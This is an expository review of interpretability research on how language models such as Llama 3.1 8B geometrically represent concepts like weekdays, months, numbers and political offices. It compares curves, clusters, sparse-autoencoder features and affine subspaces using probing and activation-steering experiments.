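If a curve reflects how a model organises a concept, moving an activation along it should change the output in an orderly way. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, following the known order of the answers.

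The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday, so the output distributions also have an order. They then compared distances between answers in the activations with distances along the output curve.

To steer the model from one answer to another, the researchers moved the activation either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output distribution *p* was from the nearest distribution *q* on the output curve, using −log Σ√(*pᵢqᵢ*), which is zero when the two are identical. The last two columns show the total of these distances over the path.

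| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

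Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the fitted curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

However, the comparison gives the curve an advantage because the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday misses the averages for Wednesday and Thursday. A chain of straight segments joining the same averages would have the same advantage as the curve, so these results don't show that the curvature between the averages matters.

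*The Shape of Beliefs* provides a better case, because it concerns a quantity with real intermediate values. In its experiments, Llama 3.2 1B read lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied and another as the standard deviation varied.

Linear probes distinguished nine means between 300 and 700 with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means, because the relevant direction changes along the curve. A researcher who tested only one pair of values would find a direction that separates them well but would not see that the representation is curved.

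The bend also affected steering. The researchers moved activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming to keep the standard deviation at its starting value of 100. Moving in a straight line spread the predictions much too widely around the middle value of 500, while following the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

### August becomes eight

Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, can add by rotating a point around a circle. Language models encode weekdays and months on rings, so they might add the same way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* by asking Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

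To locate the computation in each task, the researchers first searched for a small subspace they could copy from one prompt to another with a predictable effect on the answer. At the last position of the prompt, before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add; after that MLP, they could swap the answer. But their probes couldn't reliably find a ring of answers at that position until layers 22 to 25. The ring of starting months was present much earlier, but at the position of the month's name.

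They then copied activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums:

- When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".
- When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all such tests with months, it gave the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, more than 60% of the time.

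The second test also separates 9 from 21, which both correspond to September and would be the same point on a ring of twelve months. On some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it into a month.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the representation of the day at the day's name in the early layers. Later layers can use the plane at that position to identify the day in the question and then convert it into a number, so the model doesn't have to rotate anything on the ring.

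Llama does use other circles for the addition. Feucht and colleagues found that it represents the sum on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the angle gives the last digit. About 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, 28 in total, write to these circles. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

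A model can therefore compute with a curve, but that curve may belong to a more general concept than the one in the question. The evidence covers only forward addition in one model. In other tasks, a model may use the concept's own curve. Karkada and colleagues cite the curves in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* as an example, which a model uses to decide where to break a line.

### Seven spokes

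Even if the model does its arithmetic elsewhere, the points between Monday and Tuesday on the curve might still represent something. To test this, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they moved Llama 3.1 8B's layer 2 activation for the weekday around the curve and measured the change in the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence.

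A small step along the ring changed the later activation 3.7 times as much between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The seven areas of low sensitivity, one around each day, also extended towards the centre of the ring and beyond its edge, like spokes.

Earlier experiments found that ordinary text tends to produce activations in stable areas, where small changes have little effect. Seven stable areas separated by sensitive gaps would therefore suggest seven separate states. This evidence is indirect, since Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate naturally occurring activations. The pattern is also much weaker when they average over all directions of change. Sensitivity is then higher between days than at the days themselves by 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and only 1% in GPT-2 XL.

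The result of steering depends heavily on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, close to the end of the model, and saw the output change smoothly. When Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but steered at layer 2, the output changed in steps. Few layers remain after layer 28 to sharpen the difference between one day and the next, so a smooth response there doesn't show that the model represents the days as a continuum.

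They also looked for inputs that would place an activation between two days, starting with the time of day, in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday." Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) was outside the plane of the ring. Early and late times shifted the activation towards the previous or next day, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

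Gupta and colleagues got clearer evidence by intervening on the model's activations. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along a direction that separates early from late times and lies outside the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but in directions outside the ring.

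Another candidate was uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation stayed close to one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the day became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain. When the other day was more likely, most activations were on that day's spoke. For neighbouring days, the two spokes were too close together to separate cleanly.

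Gupta and colleagues finally took 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The typical scatter around each day was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the activations seemed to fill the gaps between days. To isolate the effect of the day from that of the surrounding text, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven clear clusters, because differences in the text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

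Subtracting the average would not have hidden a rotation, so the clusters are good evidence against rotation in these texts. But a language model reads from left to right, and every excerpt ended at the day's name, so in a phrase like "Monday evening" the model had not yet read the time at the word the researchers measured. The web texts may therefore have contained few cases that could have filled the gaps between clusters. The experiment with stated times is a better test of whether such cases fill them.

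Together, these tests make it unlikely that the weekday ring is a continuous scale of time. The days are still in calendar order, and the plane still affects the answers. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays have only seven values, which may make separate states more likely than they would be for colours. The curves in *The Shape of Beliefs* are stronger evidence of continuity than the weekday ring.

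### Offices have no calendar

A loop is harder to test for occupations than for weekdays, mainly because occupations have no order that everyone knows in advance. Seven points can go around a loop in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so weekdays are unlikely to fall in calendar order by chance. But nobody can say beforehand whether mayors should come between judges and senators, so a researcher who tries enough orders and planes will eventually find a loop that looks convincing.

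Wurgaft and colleagues list the need for a known order as a limitation of their method. *The Shape of Beliefs* similarly argues that probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not vary smoothly, because there is no conceptual continuity between them. If even Monday and Tuesday have nothing meaningful between them on the ring, the claim that a curve runs from "mayor" to "judge" needs strong evidence.

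The best shape may also depend on what the model has to do. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare circles, lines and clusters on the same activations. For each shape, they calculate the distance *d* that it predicts between every two labels. They then train a linear map *W* into three dimensions to reproduce those distances, and score it on new activations *x*:

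*stress = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²*

The prompts described three people and the dates on which they did something. When the question was who did it first, a circle had the lowest stress, and so fitted the dates best, in all three models that the researchers used for most of their analysis. When the question was who did it in a particular season, clusters fitted best in all three. Different shapes often have similar stress scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison on many splits of the data.

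Political offices might behave similarly. A scale could help a model determine which of two officials is more senior, while clusters could help it determine which is a judge. If so, reporting one shape for "politician" without naming the task would be misleading.

Some attributes of offices do vary more or less continuously, and could supply a curve:

- **Seniority** runs from junior to senior posts. If words for nearby ranks tend to appear together, the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts an open curve, like the U for four ranks in the earlier table.
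- **Status** applies to occupations in general, and researchers could take scores from surveys of occupational prestige.
- **Political position** belongs to a person or a statement more than to an office, since two senators can hold opposite views.
- **Period** distinguishes a president of the 1860s from one of the 1960s.

Hu and colleagues found directions in models for four dimensions of political opinion, but their methods could not have detected a curve. Karkada and colleagues found an open curve for historical years, and Wurgaft and colleagues found one for ages. Neither group tested seniority or status, and a curve for years or ages would not show how a model distinguishes a mayor from a senator. Even a curve for seniority would describe only how senior a role is within its category, not whether it belongs to that category.

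Seniority also correlates with other attributes. Presidents tend to be older than city councillors, so an apparent curve for seniority might be a curve for age. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this problem using arithmetic. It separates four claims: that a concept is readable, that its activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one, and that the output depends on the shape.

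To test the third claim, they remove the directions of related concepts and fit the shape again. If the evidence for the shape becomes stronger, they call the shape owned, and otherwise they call it inherited. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for the last digit may just reflect how the model encodes 21.

Kumar and colleagues applied the test to 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing, and found that 81% of the shapes were inherited. Only 46 combinations met all four criteria. The rule is strict because a shape that the removal leaves unchanged also counts as inherited. For seniority, a researcher could remove the directions for age and period and check whether the curve remains. Steering alone would not be sufficient evidence, because in the arithmetic experiments inherited shapes affected the output about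 as often as owned ones.

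## Could a broad category be a set of separate regions?

Occupations have no natural order, so "politician" may be a group of neighbouring clusters rather than a flat space or a curve, with senators in one cluster, mayors in another and nothing meaningful in between. Even weekdays, which do have an order, behaved more like seven separate states than points on a continuous scale. Shafran and colleagues developed a method that looks for such clusters without labels. They tested it on text in general and on facts about places, but not on occupations or political offices.

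### Sorting activations into regions

The method fits a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that treats activations as random draws from many Gaussian clouds. It picks region *k* with probability *πₖ* and then draws an activation from the formula given earlier, using that region's centre *μₖ* and local directions *Wₖ*:

*x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise*

The distances *z* are random, and all regions share the same noise. For a given activation, Bayes's rule then gives the probability that region *k* produced it:

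*Rₖ(x) = πₖ p(x | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(x | j)*

The mixture doesn't always assign an activation to the region with the nearest centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that senators are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second. Mayors are centred on (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first axis and 3 on the second. An activation at (3, 0) is closer to the mayors' centre, but it is four standard deviations from that centre and only one from the senators'. If both regions are equally common, the mixture assigns it to the senators with over 99.9% probability.

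Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on activations from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. They placed the initial centres by grouping 4 million activations around their nearest averages. Training then adjusted the centres, directions and noise to make 100 million activations from a large text collection as probable as possible. Rotating a region's ten directions among themselves leaves its cloud unchanged, so only the flat subspace they span has a definite meaning.

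### Broad regions, narrow regions and neighbourhoods

Some regions covered a single word or phrase, and others covered a broad theme. One broad region in Llama covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely, while moving it along the region's local directions favours fantasy, television or detective stories. In this region, the centre therefore represents membership in the theme, and the local directions represent the value within it.

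Political content can be encoded as a direction within a region defined by a single word. For example, a narrow region for the word "National" has one local direction that favours "League" and "Football", and another that favours "Committee", "Congress" and "caucus". If other political words have regions of their own, a search for one "politics" region would find only fragments of the political content.

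The balance between broad and narrow regions depends on the model. Most of Gemma's regions were narrow, and the proportion of narrow ones rose as the mixture had more regions, whereas most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000. A researcher might therefore find one region for "politician" in Llama but separate regions for "senator", "Senator" and "mayor" in Gemma, even if neither model encodes more information about politics than the other.

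To find themes that cover several regions, Shafran and colleagues linked each region to those with the nearest centres and followed the links outwards from a chosen region. One neighbourhood contained separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise. They then asked a language model whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. The model judged that at least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%.

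These figures support the idea of neighbourhoods, but 39% of regions had no neighbour with the same theme. Shafran and colleagues don't report how often the judge would find a shared theme between regions paired at random. A mixture with more regions also divides a broad theme more finely, so the number of regions that cover "emotions" depends partly on how many regions the researcher chooses to use.

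A mixture can divide a cloud that has no gaps. Two equally common Gaussian clusters with the same spread merge into a single hump if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. A mixture may still fit two regions to that hump, for example if its top is slightly too flat for one Gaussian. To show that senators and mayors are separate, a researcher would need to find a dip in the number of activations between the two centres.

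### Do the regions help to explain the model's behaviour?

Shafran and colleagues tested the regions on two benchmark tasks that require changing one piece of information inside a model. The first concerns a city's continent, country and language, and the second concerns the option a model is about to pick in a multiple-choice question. The table compares the mixture with a sparse autoencoder (the kind of dictionary of directions that revealed the weekday ring) and two supervised methods. Masking selects useful coordinates of the activation, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a flat subspace directly from the effects of interventions.

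| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
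| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder on every task, but it had an advantage. While the autoencoders were trained on general text, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own examples. They also used labelled examples to select the relevant parts of each mixture, so the complete procedure was partly supervised.

Continents are broad categories of places, so the continent results are the most relevant to "politician". Shafran and colleagues found that a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for all cities, scored the same as the mixture on all the city tasks. One flat subspace was therefore enough, and the division into regions did not measurably improve the scores. On Gemma, the mixture's centres alone also did as well as the complete mixture for continents, languages and countries,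 but given the single-analyzer result, this does not establish that a city's region determines its continent.

Regions did matter for the multiple-choice task, where the single factor analyzer scored only about 35% on both models. Using the centres alone also did poorly, scoring 39% on Gemma. So the best evidence for local geometry comes from the position of an answer in a list, not from a category with subtypes.

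For steering, the researchers moved an activation *x* part of the way to a region's centre:

*x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ*

A language model then rated whether the generated text matched the region's theme and whether it was fluent. On Gemma, steering with centres gave roughly twice the median score of steering with directions from sparse autoencoders. On Llama, its median score was about a third higher, although it did less well at the earlier of the two layers. A supervised steering method and a plain instruction in the prompt both did better than the centres.

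In a smaller test on Gemma, adding a centre to the activation as if it were a direction, instead of moving the activation towards it, lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.12. Shafran and colleagues conclude that centres represent positions rather than directions. But moving towards a centre also shrinks the original activation, while adding the centre does not, so part of the difference could come from removing competing information.

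### Clusters found by density

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, look for clusters without assuming that they are Gaussian or fixing their number. Their method, which they adapted from computer vision, has three steps:

1. Record the activations at 100,000 positions in 5,000 sentences and rescale each to length 1.
2. Compress them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method that tries to keep each point close to its 30 nearest neighbours.
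3. Apply HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of at least 50 points and labels everything else as noise.

Across five models, a median of 45% of positions fell into a cluster, so more than half were typically noise. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones, where a model is more likely to represent what a passage is about. The median score for how well density separates the clusters was 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many positions therefore lie between clusters or in sparse areas, which is hard to reconcile with the whole activation space being a set of cleanly separated regions.

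Compression may also create some of the islands. UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so it can split a continuous cloud where points happen to be sparse and then pack each piece tightly. HDBSCAN would then find gaps that exist in the compressed points but might not exist in the original activations. A researcher could test for this by running the same steps on artificial points drawn from a single Gaussian cloud with the same overall spread as the activations. Any clusters HDBSCAN found in those points would be artefacts.

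Specht and colleagues processed each layer separately, but neighbouring layers still produced similar clusters. For almost every layer, the most similar clustering came from the layer directly before or after it. This makes it unlikely that the clusters are pure noise, but it doesn't rule out artefacts, because similar activations could tear in similar places.

Two settings also limit what the method can find out about broad categories. A cluster needs at least 50 of the 100,000 positions, so a word that occurs fewer than 50 times can't form one alone. In 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia, "senator" could easily be that rare. HDBSCAN also builds a tree of clusters, from large loose ones to small dense ones, and Specht and colleagues keep only the clusters at the ends of the branches. If "politician" were a large cluster with smaller ones inside it, they would report only the smaller ones.

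Many of the clusters follow grammar instead of meaning. When a language model labelled the clusters from Llama 3.1 8B, 46% were about meaning, 45% were about grammar or the form of the text, and the rest mixed the two. Typical labels include month names, last names and definite articles. A cluster of last names would group a senator with a footballer. Specht and colleagues did not change any activations, so their results also don't show whether the models use the clusters.

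### Why separate features are weak evidence

A researcher who finds one sparse-autoencoder feature for senators and another for mayors might conclude that the offices occupy separate regions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show why this doesn't follow. A sparse autoencoder can describe a continuous shape in three ways:

- **Capture** uses one small group of features for the entire shape, as coordinates.
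- **Shattering** uses different features for different parts of the shape, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution** uses many overlapping features, none of which covers the whole shape.

More exactly, the autoencoder captures a shape if some fixed group *S*, with no more features than the shape's flat subspace has dimensions, satisfies

*‖x − Σ zᵢDᵢ‖ ≤ ε*

for every point *x* on the shape. The sum runs over the features in *S*, *Dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *zᵢ* is its strength at that point.

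Bhalla and colleagues first trained autoencoders on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when they used about four features per activation. With fewer features they tended to shatter the shapes, and with more they diluted them. The same data could therefore look like a few shared coordinates or a collection of local detectors, depending on this setting.

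They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as colours, ages, years and temperatures. The usual result was dilution. Among the features for years, some responded to a particular last digit, and so to every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire, the company behind the work, gives a simpler example in its own account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. The existence of these two features does not imply that temperature comes in two separate kinds.

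Even a straight temperature axis could produce that pair of features. Features in these autoencoders can't have negative strength, so an axis that extends both ways from the origin needs one feature for each end. Separate features therefore don't imply separate regions, whether the shape is flat or curved.

To group the features that belong to the same concept, Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together. They fit a model that gives each pair of features a coupling, after accounting for how often each is active on its own. A positive coupling means that the two features tend to be active together, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. In a comparison of three features each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three concepts cleanly, but the similarity between the features' directions, which Engels and colleagues used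 to find the weekday ring, did not.

Applied to a full dictionary, this method recovered groups of features for colours, temperature and political bias. It could also group the features for political offices, but it wouldn't show whether they cover parts of one continuous surface or separate clusters, because the features for "senator" and "mayor" would exclude each other in either case.

Bhalla and colleagues also identify a more basic problem with regions, which is that a mixture of factor analyzers explains each activation by a single region. Their own model treats an activation as a sum that can contain a point from each of several shapes. If a text can be about any of 25 offices and ten topics, in any of five languages, a sum needs 40 parts, but a mixture with a region for every combination needs 1,250. A mixture can instead represent topic and language as local directions within each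 office's region, but then it has to learn those directions again for every office.

On Llama's layer 19, a mixture explained about 55% of the variation in activations, while Bhalla and colleagues' main experiments used only autoencoders that explained more than 85%. But at two of the four layers Shafran and colleagues tested, their mixture with 32,000 regions reconstructed activations more accurately than an autoencoder. However, that mixture stores 352,000 vectors, compared with 65,000 or 131,000 for the autoencoders.

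### A cloud around one direction

A milder proposal still uses linear probes but represents a concept as a distribution of directions instead of a single one. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied 16 concepts in four groups: animals, places, sports events and films. For a concept such as "bird", they trained 1,000 linear probes, each on a different random sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions. They fitted a Gaussian to the probes' weight vectors and called it a Gaussian concept subspace.

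Directions drawn from near the centre of this Gaussian classified descriptions about as well as the original probes, and sometimes better. But the researchers tested these directions on all the descriptions, including those used to train the probes, while they tested each probe only on descriptions left out of its training. Concepts in the same group had similar directions. The directions improved steering only slightly. When the researchers steered Llama 2 7B to write joyful film reviews, directions from near the centre reached a peak joyfulness score of 2.98, compared with 3.02 for a single linear probe, but the text at that peak was somewhat more coherent.

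Despite its name, the subspace describes how much a probe changes when its training sample changes, not where bird activations lie. So it would probably shrink if each probe had more data. The samples also mix all kinds of bird, so the probes can't show whether penguins and sparrows form separate clusters.

In vision models, such mixing can hide a concept's smaller subtypes. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, found that as few as 50 to 100 images were enough to average them away. They therefore fitted one vector per image, to separate the object from its background, and then looked for clusters among the vectors. These clusters may not match the types a dictionary would list. A network may split "car" into near and distant cars, for example, while its vectors for cars overlap with those for buses and trucks. Clusters of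 politicians might likewise reflect the style of the text, such as news reports or encyclopedia entries, more than the office.

The effect of context on a word's activation is hard to subtract in language models. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in several short prompts and measured how far each word's activation moved. The strongest direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in this movement, so no single shift described it. For weekdays, subtracting the average of all seven days removed most of the effect of context. The same correction could leave some clusters that reflect only context among political roles, because context may move "senator" and "mayor" by different amounts.

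### A flat boundary around several clusters

Even if politicians form separate clusters, a linear probe could still detect them, because any number of clusters can lie on one side of a flat boundary. Some flat boundary will separate members from non-members perfectly unless a weighted average of members coincides with a weighted average of non-members. The probe's success therefore depends on where the non-members lie relative to the members, whether or not the members form a single cluster.

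In an invented example, mayors are centred on (−2, 0), ministers on (2, 0) and lobbyists on (0, *h*), with noise of 0.1 on both axes. Half the people are lobbyists, and the rest are split evenly between mayors and ministers. If *h* is 1, a flat boundary halfway between the lobbyists and the politicians on the second axis separates them almost perfectly. If *h* is 0.1, the lobbyists are almost directly between the mayors and ministers, and no flat boundary classifies more than about 75% of people correctly. A probe that first identifies the cluster is almost never wrong in either case.

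With thousands of dimensions, a few dozen clusters are unlikely to line up this badly by chance. The clusters of a broad category may also share a component, as in the earlier example with 25 kinds of politician. One direction is then enough to describe membership, however many clusters there are. Finding clusters inside "politician" is therefore not evidence against a linear description of membership, but it is evidence against describing the value inside the category with a single direction or a smooth curve.

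### When several regions are one category

A linear probe may have learned only a list of offices, so its success doesn't show that the model treats the separate regions as one category. If the model does, some other regularity should connect the regions. The simplest candidate is that regions for political offices are closer to one another than to regions for similar occupations outside politics, such as lobbyist and civil servant, when the words are equally common and the texts are of the same kind. Closeness alone is weak evidence, since words that appear in the same article can be close for many reasons.

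A stricter test, described earlier, leaves a whole office out of the probe's training data. A mixture of factor analyzers also allows local directions to be compared between regions. The directions that separate left from right among senators might do the same among mayors. Two random sets of ten directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.2%, but many regions probably share directions for things like sentence position. To indicate something specific to politics, two political regions would therefore have to overlap more with each other than with regions outside politics.

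None of these comparisons shows that later layers use the grouping. If they do, the model should respond the same way to all the regions when a question is about politicians in general, and differently when it is about the office. Moving an activation from the senators' centre to the mayors' should then change which office the model names, but not whether it classes the person as a politician. If that classification changes as often as it does after a move of the same length to the dentists' centre, "politician" is probably a label that people apply to several regions rather than a category that the model uses at that layer.

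## Which interventions can tell the possible shapes apart?

An intervention tests how the rest of the model uses an activation, whereas a probe only tests what a researcher can read from it. If moving an activation from the senators' average to the mayors' average makes the model call the person a mayor, later layers respond to the difference between those averages. But a successful edit doesn't by itself reveal the shape, since edits to the Othello network worked about as well with the misleading non-linear probe as with the correct linear directions. To tell the shapes apart, a researcher has to move activations to places where the possible shapes would lead to different outputs.

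Interventions can help tell the shapes apart by moving activations to places that ordinary text rarely reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mayors are centred on (1, 0), governors on (0.71, 0.71) and presidents on (0, 1), with noise of 0.1 on each axis. These centres fit an arc, a plane or three separate regions, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy which one the model uses. The point halfway between mayors and presidents, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.29 from the governors' centre, so few texts land there. If later layers can use every position in the plane, moving an activation to that point should produce a normal mix of offices. If they use only the arc, the output should look abnormal at that point and normal again on the arc. If they use separate regions, the answer should stay the same within each region and switch at a boundary.

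### Drawing samples from a shape

Appapogu and colleagues built MAxBench, released in September 2026, to compare shapes by their effects on a model's output. They fit a shape to a concept's activations, draw random points from it, move the model's activations towards those points and examine the text the model generates. Each text should involve the concept, and together the texts should cover all of it. A shape for animals is too loose if the model often writes about furniture, and too narrow if it writes only about mammals.

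The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, but not occupations. The first four are broad categories divided into classes, such as animals, which have six classes of five species each. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each species, country or other item, all ending in its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers deleted the name and recorded the activation just before it, at one layer in each of four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 4B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B.

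They compared ten methods, which assume five kinds of geometry:

- **A single direction.** One method takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Another, ReFT-r1, trains a direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it.
- **An affine subspace.** Five methods find a flat subspace and shift it to the concept's average activation. They use principal components, factor analysis, the weights of a linear probe, a probe that favours few dimensions (the Schatten probe), or the differences between the averages for every pair of values.
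- **A collection of directions.** This method takes the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict the concept.
- **A mixture of Gaussians.** This is Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analyzers, with 9,000 regions.
- **A curve.** This method fits a smooth curve through the average activation for each value.

To sample from an affine subspace, the researchers draw random coefficients *z* from a Gaussian centred on zero and calculate a point *p*. They then move the model's activation *h* part of the way there:

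*p = Lz + b*

*h′ = (1 − α)h + αp*

They choose the spread of *z* so that most points are about as far from the origin as real activations. For each shape, they draw 30 points per instruction for five unrelated instructions, which gives 150 outputs.

A language model then rates each output from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, adds two normalised entropies, one for individual members and one for classes:

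*D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log Z*

*pᵢ* is the share of mentions of member or class *i*, and *Z* sets the maximum entropy. If half the mentions were of lions and half of dogs, the entropy for individual animals would be log 2 / log 150, or 0.14, and the entropy for classes would be zero because both are mammals.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Text that scores 2 each for fluency, instructions and diversity but 0.2 for the concept gets 0.62. The table gives averages over all six concepts and omits curves, which the researchers fitted only for days.

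| Shape and method | Gemma 1B | Gemma 27B | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: difference of averages | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Direction: ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Affine: factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Affine: Schatten probe | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Affine: linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Affine: principal components | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
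| Affine: differences between pairs | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Random directions around the average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Every affine method beat both single directions on every model, but the scores vary a lot between concepts and subsets of the data. For the affine methods, the standard deviation is about 0.1 on Gemma 3 1B but almost 0.5 on Llama, where the best of them leads the difference of averages by only 0.13. The differences among the five affine methods are too small to interpret.

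### A better place or more dimensions?

The advantage of affine subspaces is weaker evidence for extra dimensions than it seems, because the affine methods also centre the samples on the concept's average. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to this offset, *b*. When they kept the same directions but centred the samples on the origin, scores fell on all four models. On Gemma 3 1B, the affine scores also changed little between one dimension and 16, so a line through the concept's average seems to do nearly as well as a much larger subspace.

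The sampling rule also puts single directions at a disadvantage. Their offset is zero and their coefficients are as often negative as positive, so about half the samples point away from the concept. The researchers also tried the more common method of adding the direction to the activation, but the outputs often included only a few members of the category.

Location alone was enough only on the smallest model, where sampling in random directions around the average scored 1.39, close to the affine methods. On the other three models, this sampling did worse than either single direction. Noise may be part of the reason, since random changes in thousands of irrelevant directions may have made the text less fluent. The samples' fluency scores were only 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen. Moving activations to the average without adding noise would be a cleaner test of location.

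For days of the week, the curve scored 1.93 on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 1.84 for the best affine subspace. It scored about the same on Qwen (1.73 against 1.72) and lower on Llama (1.71 against 1.81). But the curve had access to all seven days, while the affine methods had access to only some of them. When the researchers withheld days from the curve too, it scored 1.84, 1.64 and 1.69 on the same three models, no better than the best affine subspace on any of them. The benchmark also can't test whether the positions between days matter, because an output that names any day gets the full concept score.

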